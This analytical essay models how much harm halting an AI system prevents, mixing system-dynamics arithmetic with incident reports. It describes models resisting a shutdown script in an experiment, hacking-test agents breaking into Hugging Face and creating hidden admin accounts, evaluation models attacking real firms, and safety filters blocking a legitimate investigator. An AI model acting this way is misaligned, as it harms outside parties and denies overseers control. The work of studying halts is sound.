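# How Much Harm an AI Shutdown Can Still Prevent: A Stock and Flow Model

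## What stock, flow and halt mean

A stock and flow model of an AI shutdown separates the harm a system has already done from the harm it is still doing. In an invented example, a public agency uses an AI system to screen applications for a benefit, and the system wrongly refuses 100 applicants a month. It would run for 24 months if left alone, but the agency stops it at the end of month 12. By then it has wrongly refused 1,200 people. Stopping it does nothing for them, but it prevents another 1,200 wrong refusals over the following year.

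The two numbers are equal only because the stop comes exactly halfway. For simplicity, the case also assumes that the rate never changes, nobody repairs anything, and stopping has no downsides. Each of these conditions fails in real cases, and usually several fail at once.

The *stock of harm*, S, is the damage the system has done up to a given moment, minus whatever people have repaired by then. The *flow of harm*, f, is the new damage the system does per unit of time while it runs. A *halt* is any act that temporarily or permanently stops the system, or the harmful part of it, from operating. The agency could switch the whole system off. It could also let the system keep approving applications but send every proposed refusal to a caseworker, which would be a halt too, provided the caseworkers catch the errors.

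If r is the damage that people repair in a month, the stock follows from a running total:

S(this month) = S(last month) + f − r

The stock S is total past flow minus total past repair. If the flow f is 100 a month and the repair r is zero, S is 1,200 after 12 months and would reach 2,400 after 24. A halt at month 12 would prevent the 1,200 added between months 12 and 24, which is the *preventable harm*.

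Now suppose that an appeals office overturns 40 wrong refusals a month from month 7 onwards. By month 12 it has overturned 240, and the stock is 960. The halt sets f to zero and leaves r unchanged, so the office needs another 24 months to clear the rest. The preventable harm is still 1,200 refusals, because the appeals office changes r, not f.

The running example counts refusals, but the agency could instead count months of missing benefit. That count would keep rising after the halt, because 1,200 people without payments lose 1,200 months of benefit every month, whether the system is on or off, until someone reverses their refusals. Harm that continues through a system's earlier outputs is part of the residual flow.

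### System dynamics

The terms come from system dynamics, a method of simulating how quantities build up and affect one another over time, founded by Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* (Forrester, 2009) makes the sweeping claim that every system consists only of stocks and flows. Forrester compares them to company accounts, where the balance sheet lists the stocks and the profit and loss statement lists the flows that change them. He preferred running totals to the rates of change used in calculus, having met MIT students who argued that water comes out of the tap because the level in the glass is rising.

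*Stocks and Flows* (Sterman, 2009) offers a snapshot test for telling stocks from flows. If you froze the scene, the stocks would be whatever you could still count. A snapshot of the agency's files at month 12 would contain 1,200 wrong refusals. You couldn't tell from it whether the system was still adding 100 a month or had stopped the day before, so the size of the stock is no guide to what a halt would prevent. Flows also take time to measure. Sterman points out that a firm has to add up its shipments over a day or a week to get a meaningful rate. The agency likewise has to collect cases for a while before it can measure a rate of 100 a month, and the stock grows in the meantime.

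The model of a halt uses this bookkeeping but leaves out most of what system dynamics is for. Forrester cared most about feedback, in which a stock controls its own flow, as when a person filling a glass watches the level and adjusts the tap. In the running example, the flow is 100 whatever the stock. Forrester warned that lessons from very simple systems are often the reverse of what holds in complex ones, and that could happen here. Applicants who are wrongly refused may apply again and be wrongly refused a second time, which would make the flow grow with the stock. The pile of appeals may also alert a manager and bring the halt forward.

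Even without feedback, people find it hard to work out a stock from its flows. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 students on a graduate course at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store during each of 30 minutes. Of these students, 96% found the minute when most people entered and 95% the minute when most people left, but only 44% could tell when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest. Finding the fullest minute takes no calculation. The store fills for as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest where the two lines cross. The most common mistake, made by 29%, was to choose the minute when the store was filling fastest.

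People also did badly on an easier test. Thirty-seven undergraduates were shown a store that started empty, with 10 people entering and 5 leaving every minute, and wrote down how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. Eighteen got it wrong, and most of those wrote the net flow (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) instead of the stock (5, 10, 15, 20, 25). In the other experiments, simpler graphs, a familiar bathtub example and the chance to go home early for a right answer made no significant difference. Cronin and colleagues attribute the errors to the "correlation heuristic", their term for assuming that a stock has the same shape over time as its flow.

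On a chart, the agency's wrong refusals would drop from 100 a month to zero at the halt. Anyone who uses the correlation heuristic to read it will conclude that the harm has also dropped to zero, even though 1,200 people are still without their benefit.

The depth of the failure is debatable. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, a later reply to these experiments, reports that most participants answered correctly when the problems were in words. Cronin and colleagues had also tested a version that listed each minute's arrivals and departures in sentences, and 47% of participants found the fullest minute and 42% the emptiest. So putting the problem in words probably isn't enough, and the choice of words may matter a lot. Either way, writing out the totals is safer than letting people infer them from a chart of the flow.

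### Stock pollutants

Economists who study pollution make a similar distinction. A stock pollutant builds up and keeps doing damage long after its release, while a flow pollutant does its damage quickly and then disperses or breaks down. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *The Sustainability Standard* lists the pesticide DDT as a stock pollutant, since Americans still carry residues of it in their body fat even though the United States banned it in the early 1970s. The chapter's examples of flow pollutants are smog and noise.

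Stock and flow pollutants differ only in degree. Lieb (2004) points out in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve and Flow versus Stock Pollution* that, strictly speaking, even sulphur dioxide accumulates. But it stays in the atmosphere for only one to four days, so economists can treat it as a flow over the long run. Carbon dioxide stays far too long to be treated as a flow.

The arithmetic needs one new symbol. Let δ be the share of the stock that clears by itself in each period, and E the new emissions. The rule, as the University of Bologna's *Persistency & irreversibility in reference to climate change* gives it, is:

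S(this period) = E + (1 − δ) × S(last period)

Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes of pollutant a year for 12 years and then stop. The first factory's pollutant clears completely within the year (δ = 1). The second factory's pollutant clears at 5% a year (δ = 0.05), so its stock after 12 years is 100 × (1 − 0.95¹²) ÷ 0.05, or about 919 tonnes. The wrong refusals follow the same rule, with time counted in months and δ = 0, as long as nobody repairs anything.

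| | Stock in period 12, the last before the halt | Period 13 | Period 24 | Period 24 without a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollutant that clears at once | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Pollutant that persists | 919 | 873 | 497 | 1,416 |
| Wrong refusals, no repair | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

Within a year of the first factory stopping, its whole stock of pollutant is gone, though any lung disease the pollutant has caused would remain as a separate stock. Twelve years after the second factory stops, more than half of its stock remains. Stopping still helps a great deal, because the stock would otherwise be almost three times as large by then.

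The refusals are worse than either, because they don't drain on their own. They are more like old lead paint. The United States banned it in 1978, but Sterman notes that the amount in inner-city housing remained high decades later, because the only ways to get rid of it were costly removal and demolition. In the AI case, somebody likewise has to do the repairs and pay for them.

Reducing a flow without stopping it can mislead in the same way, because the stock may keep rising. Climate researchers often compare the atmosphere to a bathtub with the taps running and a slow drain. LSE's *What is meant by 'stock' and 'flow'?* uses this comparison to explain that the level stops rising only once emissions have fallen to the rate of removal. Suppose the agency's appeals office repairs 40 cases a month, and the agency retunes the system to cut wrong refusals from 100 a month to 50. The stock still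 rises by 10 every month.

### What the model takes for granted

No established, published model of AI shutdown appears to be called a stock and flow model. The parts of the model used here come from several fields, and the calculations are simple enough to show in full.

*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (2026), by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, describes the most closely related model, a simulation of AI governance built around the feedback loops that connect AI capabilities, public harm and regulation. Capabilities feed their own growth, harm makes the public angry, and the anger leads to rules that slow development. Most quantities run on a scale from 0 to 1, where a capability of 1 stands for fully general AI, and harm enters as a smooth rate of incidents. The team says the outputs depend entirely on the assumptions, and values the exercise mainly for making its members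 state them. They study what could slow AI development as a whole, so harm matters in their model as a cause of political pressure. A model of halting one deployed system needs to count the harm itself and can leave the pace of the industry in the background.

The model also assumes that the halt works technically, so the system stops when someone with the authority gives the order. This is hardly controversial for screening software on an agency's own servers, but people disagree about whether it holds for AI agents that pursue goals over many steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the problem as how to design agents that shut down on request, don't try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

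Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply, the figure fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad considers this weak support for the idea that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, because the experiment used a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance of three leading models by explaining the request more clearly. His criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish that a halt will work on any particular agent. Success is therefore a working assumption, and an optimistic one for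 some systems. Someone who puts the chance of success at 90% can multiply the preventable harm by 0.9, which reduces 1,200 to an expected 1,080.

If the halt works, its value depends on four estimates. The first is what the halt reaches, because a copy of the screening system in another office would keep refusing people. The second is timing, because at month 20 only 400 wrong refusals would remain to prevent. The third is reversibility, meaning how fully and how quickly people can undo or make up for the damage already done, which determines what happens to the 1,200 people already refused. The fourth is dependence, meaning reliance on the system that makes stopping it harmful or costly in itself. The same software may approve thousands of valid claims a month, and if the agency has let its caseworkers go, a halt leaves those applicants waiting for money they are owed. The remaining value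 of the stop is the preventable harm minus the harm from that wait and any other harm or expense that stopping causes.

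## Listing the harms a halt stops and those it leaves running

A halt prevents only the harm caused through the routes it closes. To identify those routes, an analyst chooses a unit of harm and lists every route by which the system causes harm in that unit. For each halt that somebody could actually order, the analyst then marks each route as closed, narrowed or left open.

The unit comes first because it determines what goes on the list. The agency in the running example counts wrong refusals, so its routes are all the ways the screening system can lead to one. If it counted months of missing benefit, the refusals already issued would be a route too. Some harms need more than one unit, and each unit needs its own list. For example, a hacked company that loses both passwords and customer records needs two lists, because adding passwords to records doesn't give a meaningful total.

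The easiest way to find the routes is to follow whatever leaves the system, such as saved outputs, tasks queued on other computers, passwords, and copies of the software. Suppose the screening system also produces a list of suspect addresses, and district offices have saved copies. Of the 100 wrong refusals a month, the system issues 85, and caseworkers who check applications against the saved copies account for the other 15. The system's logs would show only the 85, so a route that nobody has checked should count as open.

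### From limits on users to full withdrawal

Switching an AI model off is only one kind of halt. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the restrictions a developer can place on a model after release into five groups. The last column of the table applies each group to the benefits agency.

| Restriction on | Examples for an AI model | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
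| Users | Block some users, or admit only named ones | Two of the five districts lose access |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications built on the model | The system handles half as many claims |
| Capabilities or features | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can process, limit its autonomy | The system can approve claims but not refuse them |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes uses, cut off outside tools | The system no longer handles disability claims |
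| The whole model | Withdraw it, cut the power, destroy it, or forbid its return until an independent review | The agency switches the system off |

Developers can combine these restrictions and trigger them by hand or automatically. A frequency cap fits the word "halt" least well, because it lowers the flow without ending it.

O'Brien and colleagues also give an invented scenario in which a company rejects a partial halt. Attackers use a leaked rival model to get dangerous information out of the company's own model. The company considers cutting off the public but keeping access for a list of trusted customers. It then realises that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and carry on from there, so it removes access for everyone. In this report's terms, the company marked the trusted accounts as an open route.

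Some partial halts can be ordered but not carried out, because nobody has built a way to restrict only some users. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its most capable models. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on July 1.

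### Copies, scheduled tasks and released weights

Residual flow is new harm that continues after the halt through copies, other systems or earlier outputs. It can come from the saved address lists or from a scheduled task. For example, if the screening system has queued a batch of refusal letters on a separate mail server, the letters go out even after the system is halted. Both sources can be stopped, but this takes separate action at the district offices and on the mail server, and the person who halts the system may have no authority over either.

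Stolen credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, are harder to deal with. They work until the account owner learns of the theft and cancels them, so the organisation that halts the system can't fully prevent their misuse.

Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, once its developer has released them. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that keeps the file and sells access over the internet can refuse any request, because every request passes through machines it controls. When other people run their own copies, their requests never reach the developer. Taking down the download page prevents new downloads from that page, but the developer can't delete the copies on other people's machines or prevent their owners from altering them and passing them on.

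O'Brien and colleagues leave open-source models out of their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" there. A leak has the same effect as a release. In their scenario, the company under attack obtains the leaked model and uses it to train better defences, which may reduce the harm each copy can do but leaves all the copies running. For a model with released weights, no halt on the list stops the harms entered under "copies already downloaded".

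### Harm that feeds itself

Existing harm sometimes produces more harm without any help from the system that started it. Let g be the new harm that each unit of existing harm causes in a month. Let δ, which stood for the share of a pollutant that clears by itself, now also include the share that people repair. After a halt that closes every other route, the stock follows this rule:

S(this month) = (1 + g − δ) × S(last month)

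If g is larger than δ, the stock keeps growing after the halt. Suppose the agency enters its refusals in a register that other public offices consult. For every 100 wrong entries, these offices wrongly turn down five more applications a month and add those refusals to the register, so g is 0.05. If appeals correct 3% of the stock each month, the 1,200 wrong refusals at the halt grow by 2% a month and reach 1,522 a year later. If appeals correct 8% a month, the stock falls to 833 over the same year.

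The halt is still worth ordering in the bad case. With the system left on and the register in use from month 12, the stock would reach 2,863 by month 24, which is 1,341 more than with the halt. Without the feedback, and with appeals still correcting 3% a month, the difference would be only about 1,021. The feedback widens the difference because the refusals the halt prevents would have led to others. But to make the stock shrink, the agency has to raise δ above g or order a second halt, this time on other offices' use of the register.

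The rule is a simplification, since g can't stay constant forever. Offices would eventually run out of applicants to refuse, but g can stay above δ long enough to matter.

### Displacement and the monthly total

Users who lose one system may move to another with the same fault, which is called displacement. O'Brien and colleagues expect a full shutdown to cause more displacement than a targeted restriction, because it is more likely to break the products that customers have built on the model and send those customers to a competitor. They also worry that the competitor may be less careful.

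Anthropic made a version of this argument against the June order, saying that other public models offered comparable capability. It had a commercial interest in saying so. Even if the claim is true, displacement cancels the benefit of a halt only to the extent that people switch to those models and those models cause the same harm.

For the agency, let a be the share of the flow that continues through copies and d the share of the remainder that reappears in a replacement. The harm a halt prevents each month is:

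f × (1 − a) × (1 − d)

The copied lists account for 15 of the 100 wrong refusals each month, so a is 0.15. After the shutdown, some districts buy another screening tool trained on the same old case files, and it repeats 20% of the other 85 refusals, or 17 a month. The halt therefore prevents 100 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 refusals a month, or 816 over the 12 months the system would still have run. The simple calculation gave 1,200, which is 384 more. The copied lists account for 180 of that difference and the replacement tool for 204.

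The 20% applies only to the 85, because offices that still have their copied lists don't need to replace them. The value of d can also exceed 1. If the replacement tool wrongly refused 90 people a month where the old system had refused 85, the halt would add five wrong refusals a month.

The same arithmetic can be used to compare halts. The table assumes that the five districts are the same size, that a district that loses access on its own doesn't buy a replacement, and that caseworkers catch every error they are shown.

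| Halt at month 12 | System's own refusals stopped | Copied-list refusals stopped | Refusals by a replacement | Prevented per month | Prevented over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of five districts lose access | 34 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 408 |
| Whole system off | 85 | 0 | 17 | 68 | 816 |
| Whole system off, copied lists deleted | 85 | 15 | 17 | 83 | 996 |
| Caseworkers decide every refusal | 85 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 1,020 |
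| Caseworkers decide, copied lists deleted | 85 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 1,200 |

Taking refusal decisions away from the system prevents more harm than switching it off, because the districts still have software that handles approvals and so have no reason to buy the faulty replacement. But if caseworkers fail to catch more than a fifth of the 85 errors, the full shutdown prevents more.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

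In July 2026, AI agents taking a test of hacking ability at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In an earlier public notice, OpenAI (2026) also reported that the models had accessed four accounts on four other services.

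OpenAI had two earlier chances to stop the tests. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a run of the same hacking test, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after an internal software server crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then put a rebuilt server into service and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the public internet on July 8, and the compromise of Hugging Face followed between July 11 and 13.

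Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The intrusion came from tests running in July, so stopping the run on June 27 could have prevented the intrusion only if the halt had also covered later runs. The July 5 halt stopped the tests for a time, but it closed only the routes that responders had found.

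Hugging Face was the first to stop the intrusion, but only on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that by July 16 it had closed the way in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It still didn't know who was behind the attack. Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, as happened for several days in July while OpenAI's tests continued.

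An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets in one of OpenAI's own systems. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents.

| Route | Who acted | When |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' activity on Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | By July 16 |
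| Credentials stolen from Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Affected ones by July 16, with a wider replacement under way |
| Test runs at OpenAI | OpenAI | July 19 and 20 |
| Accounts and access left behind in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI | From July 20 |
| Other running versions of the main research model | OpenAI | Reported shut down by July 23, with one more found on July 29 |

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. They also started a full rebuild of the affected cluster and its databases. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. A halt could not recover the four code repositories that had already left the company.

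The last row of the table shows why released weights are a problem for a shutdown. OpenAI had never released the research model, held every known copy on its own systems and had an urgent reason to find them all. It still discovered another version six days after reporting that the whole family had been shut down. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could never have been sure it had found every copy.

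One event on July 19 comes close to harm that feeds itself. Agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind, so the earlier damage made new damage possible even after the runs that caused it. One case isn't enough to estimate g, but it shows why responders had to remove what agents had left behind as well as stop the runs.

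Restrictions can also block legitimate users. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters rejected its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines because the model's weights are openly available. That availability also makes such a model impossible to recall.

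### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the company began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It notified the three organisations on July 27. The two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

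In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed even longer.

One of the July incidents shows how a halt can stop a flow of harm but leave the existing stock in place. A model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The removal prevented further installations but didn't undo those 15. One of the systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into more of the company's systems. Taking the package down couldn't cancel those credentials.

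In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of the exercise. Anthropic first reported that the model had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Ending the run does not undo the copying or the deletions.

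By July 23 all the harmful runs had finished, so the halt that day could only prevent future ones. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six harmful ones, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, stopping another 10,000 runs would prevent an expected 0.43 harmful runs. But the risk wasn't spread evenly across runs. One outside partner had built the evaluations in all four incidents, and a set-up mistake had left them connected to the internet. Halting only that partner's evaluations would have blocked the known route to harm. Anthropic hadn't yet identified the incidents on July 23, however, so it had good reason to stop everything.

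The halts that followed were mostly partial. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, says the company paused cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models by outside groups, briefly paused its own, and resumed both with new safeguards. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for a better monitoring tool. Anthropic also built a much smaller halt into its tests. If a model tries to escape its test environment, a classifier blocks the action, ends that one task and alerts a person.

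Whether these halts cover the right routes depends on what caused the incidents. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, which would make the open internet connection the main route. It later concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Those faults remain in the models wherever they are used. In a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Correcting the partner's set-up would not have prevented those actions.

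Anthropic still believes that properly isolated environments would have prevented its four incidents. It also tested whether newer models share the faults, which bears on displacement. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. If those rates held in real tests, an evaluator who replaced Mythos 5 with a successor and ran the same exercises would still see about three-eighths of the harmful behaviour, so d would be about 0.38. Anthropic cautions that the simulated results may not carry over to the real world.

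## How much harm is still to come when the halt takes effect

The harm a halt prevents each month depends on which routes it closes, and the total also depends on how many more months the system would have run. To isolate the effect of timing, suppose again that the halt stops all 100 wrong refusals a month. If it stops only 68, as the full shutdown did once the sum included copied lists and a replacement tool, it prevents 68% as many refusals.

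Let D be the *time to halt*, which runs from the first harm to the moment the system stops. Let L be the *deployment lifetime*, which is how long the harmful operation would have lasted without the halt, counted from the same starting point. With a constant flow f, a system that nobody stops does f × L of harm, and f × D of that comes before the halt. The rest, f × (L − D), is the preventable harm. Dividing it by the total gives the preventable share:

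preventable share = 1 − D/L

For the agency, D is 12 months and L is 24, so the share is 50%. A halt at month 20 would prevent only 17%. If D is at least L, the share is zero because the system has already stopped by itself.

D and L both have to be measured from the first harm. Suppose the first complaint reaches the agency three months after the first wrong refusal, and the agency starts counting then. It would put D at 9 months and L at 21, and calculate a share of 57%. The halt would still prevent 1,200 refusals, but the agency's total would omit the first 300.

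### The stages of the delay

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe one possible sequence for an intervention: detect, understand, decide, intervene. To measure D it helps to split detection in two, because harm often exists for a while before anyone could notice it. The agency's 12 months might divide like this:

| Stage | What happens at the agency | Months | Wrong refusals meanwhile |
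|---|---|---|---|
| Harm doesn't show yet | Applicants wait for their letters, then slowly find out that they did qualify | 3 | 300 |
| Recognition | Complaints reach five district offices, and nobody connects them | 5 | 500 |
| Tracing | Staff compare the refused files and find the fault in the screening system | 2 | 200 |
| Decision | Managers and lawyers settle who may suspend the system | 1.5 | 150 |
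| Execution | Technicians redirect the applications and switch the system off | 0.5 | 50 |

The first two rows make up the detection lag, which is 8 months here. Because D is the sum of all five rows, a day saved at any stage brings the halt forward by a day and prevents about 3.3 wrong refusals. Speeding up a stage can't save more days than the stage takes, so even an instant off switch could prevent at most 50 wrong refusals at this agency.

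The rule assumes that the stages happen one after another. If the lawyers draft the suspension order while the staff are still tracing the fault, faster drafting saves no time unless the drafting would have finished last. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the steps may overlap, and that a precautionary shutdown can respond to a warning sign before anyone has a full explanation. Suppose the agency had sent all refusals to caseworkers as soon as it recognised the pattern, without waiting to trace the fault or settle the legal question. With half a month for execution, D would have been 8.5 months instead of 12, and 350 more people would have avoided a wrong refusal.

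Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence is conceptual and includes no measured times. The agency's stage lengths are invented, so anyone applying the method has to take stage lengths from dated incident records.

### Flows that grow or shrink

Few systems do harm at a steady rate. An agency may start with one district and add others later, so the flow of harm grows. Or it may run the software on a backlog of old claims, in which case the flow falls as the backlog clears.

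The 24 months consist of four six-month blocks. If the flow doubles every six months, the harm in the four blocks is in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8. The last two blocks contain 12 of the 15 parts, so a halt at month 12 prevents 80% of the harm. If the flow halves every six months, the ratio is 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, and the same halt prevents 3 of the 15 parts, or 20%.

For other dates, let the flow at time t be f × e^(gt), where e is about 2.718 and g is now the monthly growth rate of the system's own flow. (In the rule for harm that feeds itself, g was the new harm caused by each unit of existing harm.) Adding up the flow from the start to time t gives f × (e^(gt) − 1) / g. Subtracting the total at D from the total at L, and dividing by the total at L, gives:

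preventable share = (e^(gL) − e^(gD)) / (e^(gL) − 1)

The value of g is about 0.116 for a flow that doubles every six months and about −0.116 for one that halves every six months. As g approaches zero, the formula approaches 1 − D/L.

| Halt at | Flow doubles every six months | Constant flow | Flow halves every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 93% | 75% | 47% |
| Month 12 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
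| Month 18 | 53% | 25% | 7% |

Suppose a system starts at 100 wrong refusals a month and the rate doubles every six months. A halt with six months left out of 24 would still prevent more than half the harm, so lateness is a poor argument against halting a system whose harm is growing. Delay also does more harm as the rate rises. By month 12 the system would make 400 wrong refusals a month, and each further day of delay would add about 13, compared with about 3 at the start.

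The 80% figure assumes that growth continues for another year, which an analyst at month 12 can't yet observe. Growth might stop because the agency runs out of districts. If the flow levelled off at 400 a month from month 12, about 2,600 wrong refusals would already have been made and 4,800 would be still to come, or 65% of the total. That is still more than the 50% for a constant flow, but anyone quoting 80% should give a reason to expect more growth.

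Growth makes a late halt more valuable only if the halt affects whatever is growing. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, worry that AI systems could help terrorists make a pathogen. They note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection and sequencing. Switching off the AI model that helped design a pathogen might prevent a second pathogen, but it would not slow the spread of the first, because people would still infect one another. The 80% would therefore not apply to harm from the first pathogen.

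### When D and L are uncertain

An organisation planning ahead knows, at best, the averages of D and L, not their actual values. With a constant flow, putting those averages into 1 − D/L never overstates the share of expected harm that a halt can prevent, and often understates it badly.

Suppose D and L are each equally likely to be 6 or 18 months, independently of each other. Both average 12 months, so the formula gives zero. But in one of the four equally likely combinations, the halt comes at month 6 of an 18-month lifetime and prevents 12 months of harm. In the other three, it prevents nothing. On average, the halt prevents 3 months of harm out of an average lifetime of 12, or 25%.

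The formula goes wrong because it uses averages, which let late halts offset early ones. A halt that would have come a year after the system had ended prevents no harm, but the averages count it as adding a year of harm.

A standard way to describe waiting times of very uncertain length is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of an ending in the next month is the same however long the wait has already been. Suppose D and L are independent and both follow it, with averages of 12 and 24 months. Each month there is roughly a 1 in 12 chance that the halt arrives and a 1 in 24 chance that the system ends by itself. The halt is therefore twice as likely to come first, and it does so in two-thirds of cases. When it does, the system has on average another 24 months ahead of it, because past survival makes no difference to what remains. The expected saving is two-thirds of 24, or 16 months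 out of an average of 24. In general:

expected preventable harm ÷ expected total harm = mean L / (mean L + mean D)

If halts take 12 months on average and systems last 24, this gives 67%, instead of the 50% given by the ratio of averages. At 100 wrong refusals a month, the expected number prevented is 1,600 instead of 1,200. If both averages are 12 months, the result is 50% instead of zero, so an organisation still has good reason to be able to halt its systems even when halts take as long, on average, as the systems last.

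The 67% is a share of all the expected harm, so long-lived systems count for more. Calculating 1 − D/L for each system, with zero for late halts, and averaging the results gives about 45%, but that average gives a system that ran for two months the same weight as one that ran for five years. The 67% figure is the right one for estimating how much harm halts will prevent across many systems.

The exponential assumption raises the share, though. If the agency has a firm contract for exactly 24 months and only D is uncertain, the share is 57%. The share also depends on the assumption that D and L are independent. Errors in an obscure tool that nobody audits may go unnoticed for longer, and the tool may also stay in use for longer, so that D and L rise together. If D were always exactly half of L, the share would return to 50%, however uncertain the two were. An agency that has reached month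 12 with the system still running should estimate only how many months remain, instead of using averages for the whole lifetime.

### Damage out of proportion to the stock

All of these shares count each unit of harm equally. Sometimes the 2,000th wrong refusal does more damage than the first, or less.

Suppose the agency doesn't start hearing appeals until the system has stopped, and then clears 40 a month. With 1,200 cases, the last person waits 30 months and the average person 15, for a total of 18,000 months of waiting. With 2,400 cases, the last person waits 60 months and the average person 30, for a total of 72,000. Twice as many refusals cause four times as much waiting, because each new case joins a longer queue. The halt at month 12 therefore prevents 50% of the refusals but 75% of the waiting.

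Damage to the agency's reputation could instead slow as wrong refusals accumulate, because the first few hundred might make the news and lose the agency most of the public's trust. If the damage grows with the square root of the stock, 71% of it has happened by the halfway point and the halt prevents only 29%.

Both cases fit one formula. If damage is proportional to the stock raised to a power p, the flow is constant and nobody repairs anything, then:

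preventable share = 1 − (D/L)^p

Here p is 2 for the queue and ½ for the reputation.

If damage occurs only when the stock reaches a threshold, the halt prevents either all of it or none. Suppose the appeals office breaks down when the stock of wrong refusals reaches 2,000. The breakdown would come at month 20, so a halt at month 12 prevents it. If the threshold is 1,000, the office has already broken down in month 10. If it is 3,000, the office would never have broken down, so the halt prevents nothing. An agency that knows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 0 and 2,400, with every value equally likely, has a 50% chance of preventing the breakdown. The halt therefore prevents half the damage in expectation, the same as for a constant flow with proportional damage.

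Thresholds also raise an objection to the whole approach, because a single catastrophe may do all its damage at once and leave no flow to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues are partly concerned with disasters from which humanity could never recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an AI system wouldn't have to stay active throughout such a disaster. In a vulnerable enough society, one action could set off failures that spread by themselves from one institution or network to the next.

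If all the harm happens at once when a threshold is crossed, waiting for harm and then halting can't prevent any of it. The delay D is measured from the first harm, so any D above zero is too late. A halt then has value only if it takes effect before the threshold is crossed.

Before the threshold, risk builds up with time. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each month that it runs. Over 24 months, the chance is 21%. If nothing has happened by month 12, a halt then removes the remaining 11% chance, and its expected value is 11% of the damage. I made up the 1% for this example. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to put a probability on extinction, and I know of no general way to measure such a monthly risk for a system that has not yet failed.

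The agency also learns of its fault from the people it has refused, but a system that has not yet failed has no victims to report it. The decision to halt therefore has to rest on warning signs such as test results and near misses. Not every disaster is final, however, and there may still be a flow of harm to stop after one that is severe but limited. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence of severe disruption is much weaker than evidence of permanent loss.

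### Estimating how long the system would have run

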